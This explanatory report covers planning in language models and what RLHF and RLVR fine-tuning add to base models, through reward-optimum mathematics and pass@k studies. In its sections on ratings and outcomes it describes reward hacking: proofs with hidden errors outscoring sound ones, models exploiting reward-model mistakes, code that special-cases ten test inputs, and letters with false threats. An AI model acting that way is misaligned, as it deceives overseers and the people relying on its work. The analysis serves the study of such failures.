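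In one problem, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The correct code sets the sort function to use element 1, since Python counts from 0. Eight tokens before the "1", the tuned model wrote a comma so that it could add this setting. When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test.

They examined 60 problems that the tuned model could solve and classified 24 of them. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. They counted it as improvising if features for a token had no effect until just before the model wrote it. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, there would have been about a 1 in 80 chance of all six being planned problems. However, planned problems may simply be harder.

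When the base model had to write a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), it was planning for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign gave the right formula. In another failure, the base model planned for the wrong function. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice among plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. They found no planning when the tuned model completed the couplet about the carrot, which it ended with "a crunchy habit".

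Maar and colleagues have broader evidence on the same question, because they tested nearly all their models in both base and tuned versions. The base models also prepared for their rhymes, though usually less strongly than the tuned ones. Steering at the line break worked well in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and also worked in their base versions. Pretraining alone can therefore produce this kind of planning.

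Next-token training probably leads a network to plan ahead only where planning improves prediction enough. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes small networks trained from scratch this way. Their activations mostly held information about the next few tokens when the text came from an artificial grammar. In path-finding puzzles, where the first step depends on the destination, they also held substantial information about later steps. These measurements show that the information was present, but not whether the networks used it.

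Reinforcement learning might encourage more planning. Hanna and Ameisen note that under teacher forcing, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, it would have to continue from its own "a" and might receive a lower reward for the whole sentence. The hypothesis is reasonable, but comparing base and instruction-tuned models can't test it well, because instruction tuning often combines imitation with reward.

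The longest plans that researchers have confirmed by intervention in these studies span about a line of verse or a function call. In the tests on Qwen-3, planning more than a word or so ahead was rare.

### From words to moves

To write toward a rhyme such as "rabbit", a model has to predict which words in its own text will lead there, but not events outside the text, such as how a landlord will respond to a letter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of planning in a model whose actions do change its surroundings, though only in a simple simulated world.

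One study tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its instructions were to reach a goal square on a grid by the shortest route. At each step it saw a text map of the grid and chose to move up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the model made 3,000 runs. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors but got a third of its moves wrong in the densest mazes.

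Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as drifting to the right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

The model did less well when the key had no use. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Where two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. Something other than the stated goal was therefore affecting its moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how keys and doors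 work.

The researchers next trained probes to reconstruct the map from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. They usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but recovered the walls poorly. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover, but the model's next move was easier to predict.

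| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares on the map | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | off by 3.2 steps | off by 2.7 steps |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from surveying the grid to choosing a move. But by the end of its reasoning the model has often written down its chosen move, so the later probe may be detecting a decision already stated in the text. A probe applied before the reasoning predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because routes often repeat the same move several times in a row, and a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also beat it.

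On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map the probes recovered. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map. This is weak evidence, since an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the recovered map slightly less well than the real one.

Interventions gave little support to the probe results. The researchers took pairs of grids that called for different moves and patched activations from one into the other at a single layer. In 456 attempts, the model never changed its move. Patching every layer at once did change the move, but that is close to giving the model the other map or answer. Information about the map may be spread across many layers, but nobody has shown that the model uses the map or plan that the probes found. The study also didn't include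 a base model.

A model that can see the whole grid can find its route without learning from the results of its moves. Arghal and colleagues also hid each part of the grid until the model came near it. GPT-OSS-20B then retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. The much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes, and its reasoning rarely mentioned its earlier moves.

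## What fine-tuning can change in theory

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already writes, which suggests that the base model limits what training can achieve. The strength of that limit depends on how training weighs reward against staying close to the starting model. In RLHF, the starting model has usually had supervised fine-tuning, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but the mathematics is the same for a base model.

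### The best possible result of training by reward

The usual measure of how far a model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives an output y the probability π₀(y), and the trained model gives it π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

with the sum taken over all possible outputs. It is zero if the two models agree, and large if the trained model often writes things that the base model almost never wrote. Training then tries to maximise

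average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible π. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which a constant λ enforces. At the optimum, a small change in the probability of any output brings no gain, so the derivative is zero:

r(y) − β [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

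Here r(y) is the reward for output y. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that this is the only optimum and connects it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics. The formula for temperature has the same shape, with β in place of the temperature and the reward in place of the raw score.

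If a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct solution by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, and halving β squares it.

| Base model's chance of a correct solution | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.96 | more than 0.9999 |
| One in a million | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| One in a billion | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
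| Zero | 0 | 0 |

Ideal training multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor. If a base model solves an equation by the textbook method 0.9 per cent of the time and by an unusual shortcut 0.1 per cent of the time, ideal training at β = 0.1 makes it succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, but it will still use the textbook method nine times as often as the shortcut.

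In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) compare the base model to a prior belief and the reward to new evidence. Bayes' rule also multiplies a prior by the weight of the evidence and rescales the result. As β shrinks toward zero, the optimum becomes the base model's mix of correct solutions with everything else removed. Sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong answers would produce the same mix without any training.

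With no penalty, the formula no longer gives a unique answer, because any mixture of the highest-scoring outputs is equally good. If a single output scores highest, the optimal model writes only that one, even if the reward reflects people's preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues list studies in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation where maximising reward made a model's text less fluent and less varied.

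### The support argument

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) bases a general argument about RLVR on the last row of the table. It defines a model's support on a problem as the set of correct outputs that the model gives a probability above zero. RLVR trains a model on its own attempts. If the base model can never write a solution, that solution never earns a reward, so training can't make it more probable. The paper concludes that RLVR can't add anything to the base model's support, so even with unlimited attempts, the trained model can't solve a problem that was impossible for the base model.

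Even if fine-tuning can only reinforce what a base model already produces by chance, the trained model could still exceed human level. A base model might occasionally write a correct proof that no person has found, and an automatic proof checker would reward it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exact zeros rarely occur. The formula that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities gives every token at least a small probability, so a base model has some chance of writing any given text. They therefore replace zero with a small cutoff, such as one in 10,000, below which a solution is unlikely to turn up during training.

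The cutoff makes sense only for the combined probability of all correct solutions to a problem, because almost any particular long text falls below it. If a model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 0.9, it will write that exact solution about once in 10²³ attempts, even if it nearly always solves the problem in some wording. Wu and colleagues sensibly count solved problems instead of individual texts in their experiments.

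They also prove an upper bound on the probability that a trained model can give to an output below the cutoff. Without deliberate exploration, the bound is at least √(2δ), where δ is the limit on the KL divergence from the base model, so it restricts only training that barely changes the model. For example, raising the success rate on a problem from 10 to 50 per cent takes a divergence of at least 0.51. The bound is then at least √(2 × 0.51), which is slightly more than 1, so it rules out nothing.

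The first version of the paper also includes a theorem that training by reward never makes a model's outputs more varied. A later version contains a counterexample, in which a model's outputs become more varied when training raises its success rate from 10 to 50 per cent. The subtitle also changed, from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin".

A better argument for a limit is that rare solutions take many attempts to find. A solution with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. If the model makes eight attempts during training at a problem that the base model solves once in a billion tries, all eight will almost certainly fail and get the same reward of 0, which provides no information about how to solve the problem. The table's figures are for the optimum, which training may not reach, so they overstate how much more likely such solutions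 become in practice.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a version of this. If rewards come only at the end of a solution, the number needed to go beyond the base model can grow exponentially with the solution's length. If each step earns its own reward, the number grows only in proportion to the length. For example, if the base model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step of a 20-step proof right, it would need about 10²⁰ attempts to succeed once when only the finished proof is checked. If every step is checked, it would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in all.

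### How training can get past the base model

The calculation so far treats each problem separately, as if the model were a table of outputs. But a network uses the same weights for every problem, so training on easy problems also changes what it does on hard ones.

Suppose a model gets each step of an algebra problem right 70 per cent of the time. It solves a two-step problem in 49 per cent of its attempts and a 20-step problem in 0.08 per cent. If training on two-step problems alone makes it 95 per cent reliable per step, and this reliability carries over, its success rate on 20-step problems becomes

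0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent.

The model never had to solve a 20-step problem during training. The support argument technically holds, since the base model had a small chance of success, but it gives no reason to expect the trained model's success rate to stay small.

Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why RLVR sometimes helps greatly on puzzles that the base model rarely solves. One such puzzle is to colour the points of a graph so that connected points have different colours. The base model may make most of the individual choices well but seldom get them all right at once. They also offer a less interesting explanation, that training teaches the model to write its answer in the format that the checker accepts. An experiment needs to rule that out before anyone can call the improvement a new ability.

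Developers can also train in rounds, starting each round from the model the last one produced. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-billion chance of success rises to 0.00002 after the first round, 0.33 after the second and more than 0.999 after the third. One round with a third of the penalty would have the same optimum, but training in rounds makes successes easier to find. After the first round, the model needs about 45,000 attempts per success instead of a billion.

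The first round of training still needs some correct solutions to learn from, and a billion attempts at one problem is too many. Developers can start with easier problems. A model that has become reliable on two-step problems will solve enough five-step ones to learn from them, and later enough 20-step ones. Developers can also add solutions that the base model would never have written, taken from a textbook or a stronger model, for example.

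### Ratings and results

Whether repeated training can take a model past human level depends on where the reward comes from. To train the model that writes letters to landlords, a developer could pay people to rate how persuasive each letter looks, or could send the letters and record which ones got the rent lowered. Raters judge the action by predicting how landlords will respond, while the second method measures the outcome. An odd, blunt letter that works better than anything a person would have recommended will earn a high reward only under the second method.

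A developer who rewards outcomes doesn't need to know what a good solution looks like. For example, they could build a simulator of moving objects, set random targets, and reward a model for reaching them, without knowing which tricks of mechanics it will discover. Program tests, proof checkers and games also don't require anyone to know a solution beforehand. RLVR on maths problems with stored answers requires someone to know the answer, but not how to derive it.

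Raters can reward better work than they could produce, as long as they can recognise it. For example, someone who can't factor a 40-digit number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Raters can recognise more good work with extra time, tools or expertise. When they can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training doesn't favour the good work.

The formula for the optimum shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a base model asked for a proof writes a sound one 10 per cent of the time, one with a hidden error 30 per cent of the time and an obviously bad one 60 per cent of the time. Raters give the obviously bad proofs a score of 0 and the sound ones 0.8. They give the proofs with a hidden error 1, because an argument looks cleaner when it skips the difficult part.

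| Penalty | Sound | Hidden error | Obviously bad | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.38 |
| β = 0.5 | 15% | 67% | 18% | 0.79 |
| β = 0.2 | 11% | 88% | 1% | 0.97 |
| β = 0.1 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0.99 |

With a strong penalty, training improves the proofs, mainly by removing the obviously bad ones. As the penalty weakens, the average rating keeps rising even though sound proofs become rarer than they were before training.

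In RLHF, a reward model usually stands in for the raters, and it makes mistakes of its own. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting such mistakes, as a pervasive failure. A reward model learns from a limited set of texts. As training changes the language model, its output becomes less like that set, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Even slightly rewording a text can change its score considerably. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives this as a reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

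Raters also disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF studies in which raters comparing the same pair of outputs agreed 68 and 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. If there is a right answer and raters err independently, 70 per cent agreement implies that each rater is right about 82 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on many raters can average out independent errors, just as a chess network at low temperature averages out different players' blunders. It can therefore judge better than any one of its raters, but it will still learn the mistakes they share.

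Rewarding outcomes can also train the wrong behaviour, because the reward depends on what the developer measures. If a program has to pass ten tests, a model can earn full reward by writing code that recognises those ten inputs and returns the expected results. The landlord's decision is harder to fake, but a letter with false threats might lower the rent. A model trained on such outcomes could become better than people at getting rents lowered without improving at anything its developers wanted.

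Rewarding outcomes doesn't necessarily make a model consequentialist, either. If mentioning a cheaper flat always works during training, a model that does it out of habit gets the same reward as one that forecasts the landlord's response, so the formula doesn't favour forecasting. If some prompts warn that the landlord throws such letters away, the habit fails on those prompts, and at β = 0.1 the odds shift 22,000-fold toward letters written with the warning in mind. Varied training, in which the same approach works in some situations and fails in others, should therefore encourage consequentialist behaviour more than many similar successes would.

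### Choosing among samples instead of training

An outer loop can use the same check without changing the model's weights. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this is 63 per cent. Ideal training at β = 0.1 raises the success rate of a single attempt to 96 per cent, and the outer loop would need about 3,100 attempts to match that. For solutions that are very rare in the base model, one attempt by the ideally trained model has about the same chance of success as 22,000 attempts by the base model.

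Training by reward can thus work like a selection process whose results are stored in the weights. A trained model no longer needs the check when someone uses it. This matters for letters to landlords, since nobody can send a thousand versions and keep the best. Selection without training doesn't teach the model anything, so the thousandth problem takes as many attempts as the first. Steven Byrnes thinks the models in his sealed box would also need ideas to be selected by results and stored in the weights to make lasting progress.

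Both methods have diminishing returns when outputs earn graded scores. Suppose the base model's scores follow a bell curve. The best of 1,000 outputs then lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Ideal training raises the average score by

√(2 × KL) standard deviations

so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Korbak and colleagues report that the reward rose in roughly this way in one team's RLHF experiments, and that their Bayesian account had not yet explained it. A bell curve of scores would be a simple explanation.

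### Predictions that an experiment could refute

If training only reweights what the base model already does, the trained model should solve only problems that the base model would also solve given enough attempts. This prediction is hard to refute without specifying how many attempts are enough, because the base model assigns every text some probability. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the base model's success rate could still be as high as 0.037 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Ideal training at β = 0.1 would raise that rate to 89 per cent.

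A test on many problems is much stricter. Suppose a base model makes 8,192 attempts at each of 1,000 new problems and never succeeds. Its average success rate is then below about 0.0000004, and reweighting at β = 0.1 could raise it to no more than about 0.8 per cent. If one round of training with that penalty produced a model that solved a tenth of these problems on its first attempt, reweighting problem by problem could not explain the result, but transfer of learning from easier problems could. The transfer explanation would fail if the trained model became much more reliable on two-step problems but no better than before on 20-step ones.

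Reweighting makes two other predictions that can be tested with far fewer attempts. The first is that correct solutions with the same reward keep their relative proportions. If the shortcut that was nine times rarer than the textbook method becomes the more common of the two, even though both earn the same reward, training has done something other than reweight. The second is that the trained model does at least as well as the base model on the training problems when both get the same number of attempts, even if that number is large. Wu and colleagues prove that ideal reweighting can't lower pass@k for any k, because it never lowers the chance that an attempt is correct. However, they also report experiments in which base models overtake their trained versions at large k. This means that real training has lost solutions that ideal reweighting would have kept, although such results are often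 taken to show that training only reweights.

To test whether raters' judgement sets a limit, researchers could train one copy of a base model on novices' ratings, another on experts' ratings and a third on measured results. If judgement is the limit, the first copy's work should stop improving, or start to get worse, while novices' ratings of it are still rising. The copy trained on experts' ratings should improve more before this happens, and the copy trained on results should do better than both. If all three stop improving at the same level, the cause is more likely to be the base model or the difficulty of finding better solutions.

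## Base and fine-tuned models compared by repeated sampling

Two well-known results seem to conflict on how much fine-tuning adds. In 2023, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the fine-tuned model 74.0, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability at exams came mainly from pretraining. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a base model by RLVR alone, without supervised fine-tuning first. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a difficult American school competition, the base model got 15.6 per cent right in single attempts, and the trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, got 71.0 per cent.

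The results differ partly because raters rewarded GPT-4 for replies they liked, while DeepSeek's program rewarded correct answers. The tests also differ. A multiple-choice question needs only a letter, while an AIME problem needs a long chain of correct steps, so small gains in reliability add up. DeepSeek's model may have improved by learning to solve new problems, or by becoming reliable at problems that the base model already solved occasionally.

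### Counting successes over many attempts

To tell these apart, researchers give both models many attempts at each problem and compare their pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They first sample a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

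pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 attempts out of 128 are correct, the estimate for 64 attempts is

1 − (64 × 63) / (128 × 127) ≈ 75 per cent.

Substituting the observed success rate of 2/128 for p in the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would give only about 64 per cent. Unlike the formula with C, this method gives estimates that are too low on average.

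Researchers took success at large k as a model's limit because of the support argument that RLVR can only reinforce solutions the base model already writes. An average over single attempts, or a majority vote, would miss a solution that the model finds once in 500 tries. By this argument, a solution that the base model finds even once doesn't count as a new ability of the trained model.

### The curves that cross

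Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Another team had already trained a version of each by RLVR on school and competition maths, rewarding only correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues gave the base and trained versions the same prompts, without worked examples, and let each make up to 1,024 attempts at every problem from six benchmarks.

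The trained models did better on every benchmark when k, the number of attempts per question, was small, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate questions in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128, or roughly 24 questions. Two other trained models, chosen because they were strong on AIME, started up to 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as k increased. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming and on maths problems with pictures, although these starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

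Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and followed what happened over the run.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
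| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 training steps. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems, but on new problems its score rose 3 points with one attempt and fell 4 points with 256 attempts.

Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while lowering it on repeated attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and after training it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 0.1 per cent of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model almost certainly solves the first but has only a 23 per cent chance of solving the second, for an average of 61 per cent. With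 10,000 attempts, the trained model would almost certainly solve both as well.

The results for individual problems are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Yue and colleagues also checked, on only two problems, how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as much as the base model assigned to its own more typical solutions.

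They conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can reach, but their own results are mixed. When they compared six RLVR algorithms at 256 attempts, all six trained models scored higher than the base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and three did on the new olympiad problems. The margins were at most 1.2 points, which is weak evidence of improvement, but the results do show that RLVR does not always lower pass@256.

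Raising the trained model's temperature, to make its answers as varied as the base model's, closed only part of the gap. A small KL penalty, which should have kept the model close to its starting point, left single-attempt performance about the same but greatly reduced pass@128. Neither result fits ideal reweighting, which never lowers pass@k.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate long solutions written by R1, its much larger reasoning model. The distilled model beat the base model by a wide margin at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. A network of this size can therefore learn to solve problems that it couldn't solve after pretraining, so the bound they found on RLVR isn't a bound on the network. Imitation helped more than RLVR here because the examples contained solutions that the small model would seldom or never have written.

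### Getting more from a base model without training it

If base models can already solve many of these problems, a better way of sampling might bring the solutions out. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that needs no training, no reward and no answer checker. It aims to sample whole answers with probabilities proportional to

p(answer)^α

where p is the base model's probability for the complete text and α is greater than 1.

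This differs from lowering the temperature, which works on one token at a time. Suppose that a model begins with approach A 60 per cent of the time and approach B 40 per cent of the time. Approach A leads equally often to three different solutions, so each has a probability of 0.2. Approach B always leads to the same one. At a temperature of 0.25, the model picks A about 84 per cent of the time, since only the first choice matters. With α = 4, the solution that follows from B has a probability of

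0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 84 per cent.

The method therefore favours first steps that lead to continuations to which the model assigns high probability. Adding up the probabilities of all possible texts is infeasible, so the method uses a standard approximation, Markov chain Monte Carlo. A program picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities of the two versions. It repeats this many times as the answer gets longer.

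With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampling method raised accuracy on MATH500 from about 50 to about 75 per cent, compared with about 79 per cent for a version trained by RLVR on similar problems. On programming problems, which the RLVR training hadn't covered, the sampling method did slightly better than the trained model. *Reasoning with Sampling* takes this as a sign that ordinary sampling leaves much of a base model's ability unused. The base model evidently gives its correct solutions higher probabilities, as complete texts, than most of its wrong ones. That is why the method works without a checker, and why it should fail on problems where the model's most probable solution is wrong. The method also has to generate several times as much text for each answer.

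Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, changed the base model's activations instead. They identified recurring kinds of reasoning step in models trained to think before answering, such as checking a result or trying another approach. For each kind, they found a steering vector that makes a base model write that kind of step. As the base model worked on problems, they added the vectors when a thinking model would have taken the corresponding steps.

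On two sets of maths problems, steering only 12 per cent of the base models' tokens recovered up to 91 per cent of the gap between base and thinking models. This supports the idea in the title, that base models can already carry out the steps and later training mainly teaches them when to do so. But 91 per cent was the best result among several pairs of models. The timing of the steering also came from a thinking model, and knowing when to doubt a calculation may be a large part of mathematical ability.

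### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Where a checker looks only at the final answer, pass@k gives a model many chances to guess it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would get any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64 per cent.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on the hardest questions that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5 per cent. On grade-school maths, they found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model then had correct reasoning for 5 of 6 hard problems, leaving out an ambiguous seventh, and the trained model for 4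 of 6. The curves also crossed on coding tasks, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes a full set of tests. Guessing alone therefore can't explain the result.

What counts as correct reasoning is less clear. One of the two AIME solutions printed as examples of the base model's correct reasoning contains two mistakes. The problem states how many of a town's 900 residents own each of four things, and asks how many own all four. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 where its own formula requires 905. The mistakes cancel, and it gets the right answer, 73. The formula is sound, so this is far better than a guess, but a model that made the same mistakes on another problem would usually get it wrong.

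In another 2025 study, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if another language model judged that both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, an RLVR-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large k. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite this among the more optimistic results about RLVR. It suggests that some of the base models' lead at large k comes from attempts that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, though the strength of this evidence depends on how well the judge detects such faults.

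### Training for longer, and on the wrong problems

Another objection is that most of these models had too little training to learn anything new. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They kept a KL penalty but periodically replaced its reference model with the current one, which amounts to training in rounds. On some tasks, including puzzles that the starting model failed in every attempt, the trained model scored higher than the starting model at every k they tried.

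The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On several maths benchmarks, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell, as in the earlier results. The starting model was also distilled, so *ProRL* doesn't compare a base model with its trained version. Some of the gains on unfamiliar puzzles may come from learning the answer format.

More training had the opposite effect in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent with 256 attempts.

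They explain this with the formula for repeated attempts. The model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, a reasonable guess at its success rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate will almost certainly succeed within 256 attempts:

1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 0.0000000000000014

Further training on that problem can raise the score for single attempts, but it can't raise the problem's pass@256 any further. It still makes the model's most probable solutions more probable at the expense of others, and because all problems share the same weights, solutions to other problems may become less probable too. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. On their account, pass@256 can fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems, because it more quickly loses the ability to solve others.

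The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 problems from three benchmarks. After two training passes, the trained model solved 70 of these 265 at least once. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them, and it failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved at least once.

The losses are better established than the gains. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, and the two models together solve it c times, the chance that all c successes come from one given model is about 1 in 2^c. A single success by the fine-tuned model on a problem the base model never solved is therefore weak evidence of a gain. After 20 passes, only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 lost ones. With hundreds of problems, chance could produce a few cases as striking as those three, but it is unlikely to produce 32.

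An experiment by Chen and colleagues gave the idea better support. They trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Every attempt received a reward of −1, so training could only make the wrong solutions less probable and other outputs more probable. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with successes gave progressively worse results as the success rate rose.

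They then built a practical method that gives most weight to such problems. It matched or exceeded the base model at 256 attempts on all four of their benchmarks and clearly beat it at one attempt. But most of the gains at 256 attempts were tiny, such as 0.2 points on the 272 Minerva questions, which is less than one question. The largest, 10 points on AIME 2025, was three problems out of 30. The results show that RLVR needn't narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but they are much weaker evidence that it can widen that range. They come from one 7-billion-weight model, with a single run per method.

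### Help with problems the model never solves

The most common RLVR algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt at a problem against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

In the earlier example of 17 × 24, three of the eight answers were correct, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

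Cai and colleagues tried to train a model to solve such problems. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it almost never solved and those it just failed to solve. A stronger model wrote detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the first model to imitate them. They then trained it with GRPO on a range of problems matched to its current ability. They ran this cycle three times.

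The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three benchmarks, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed every attempt, 226 were solved at least once after training with the curriculum. Since 350 cases were unsolved after training, about 38 that a starting model had solved must have become unsolved.

This doesn't show what reward can do alone, because training on the stronger model's solutions is a small amount of distillation. Cai and colleagues report results for the starting models, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, but not for a model that only imitated the solutions. Forty examples are few compared with the thousands in ordinary distillation, so reward may well have produced most of the improvement once there was something to reinforce. A comparison without the GRPO stage would show how much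 came from imitation alone.

The starting scores are also questionable. Cai and colleagues report that one of the five starting models, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, solved no AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt and 16.7 per cent within 256 attempts, less than half the figure for the older Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek had reported 86 per cent for the same model in single attempts. Perhaps a length limit cut off its answers, or the checker couldn't parse them. In either case, the starting model may already have been able to solve, under better conditions, some of the problems that it solved only after the curriculum.

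### A search agent's two attempts against sixteen

Nearly all of these experiments use problems that a model answers in one go. *KARL* (2026), a paper from Databricks AI Research, tests RLVR on agents that search large collections of documents, decide what to look for next and write an answer. One agent trained on biomedical questions, with a search tool covering about 27 million text passages. Its score on each question was the share of required facts in its report. Three rounds of training raised its average score from 66 to 85 per cent.

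The paper then compares the best score among k attempts before and after training. After three rounds of training, one attempt by the trained agent scored as well as the best of eight by the starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, and the best of two attempts by the trained agent beat the starting model's best of sixteen. The trained agent scored higher at every k, and its best-of-k scores rose with each round.

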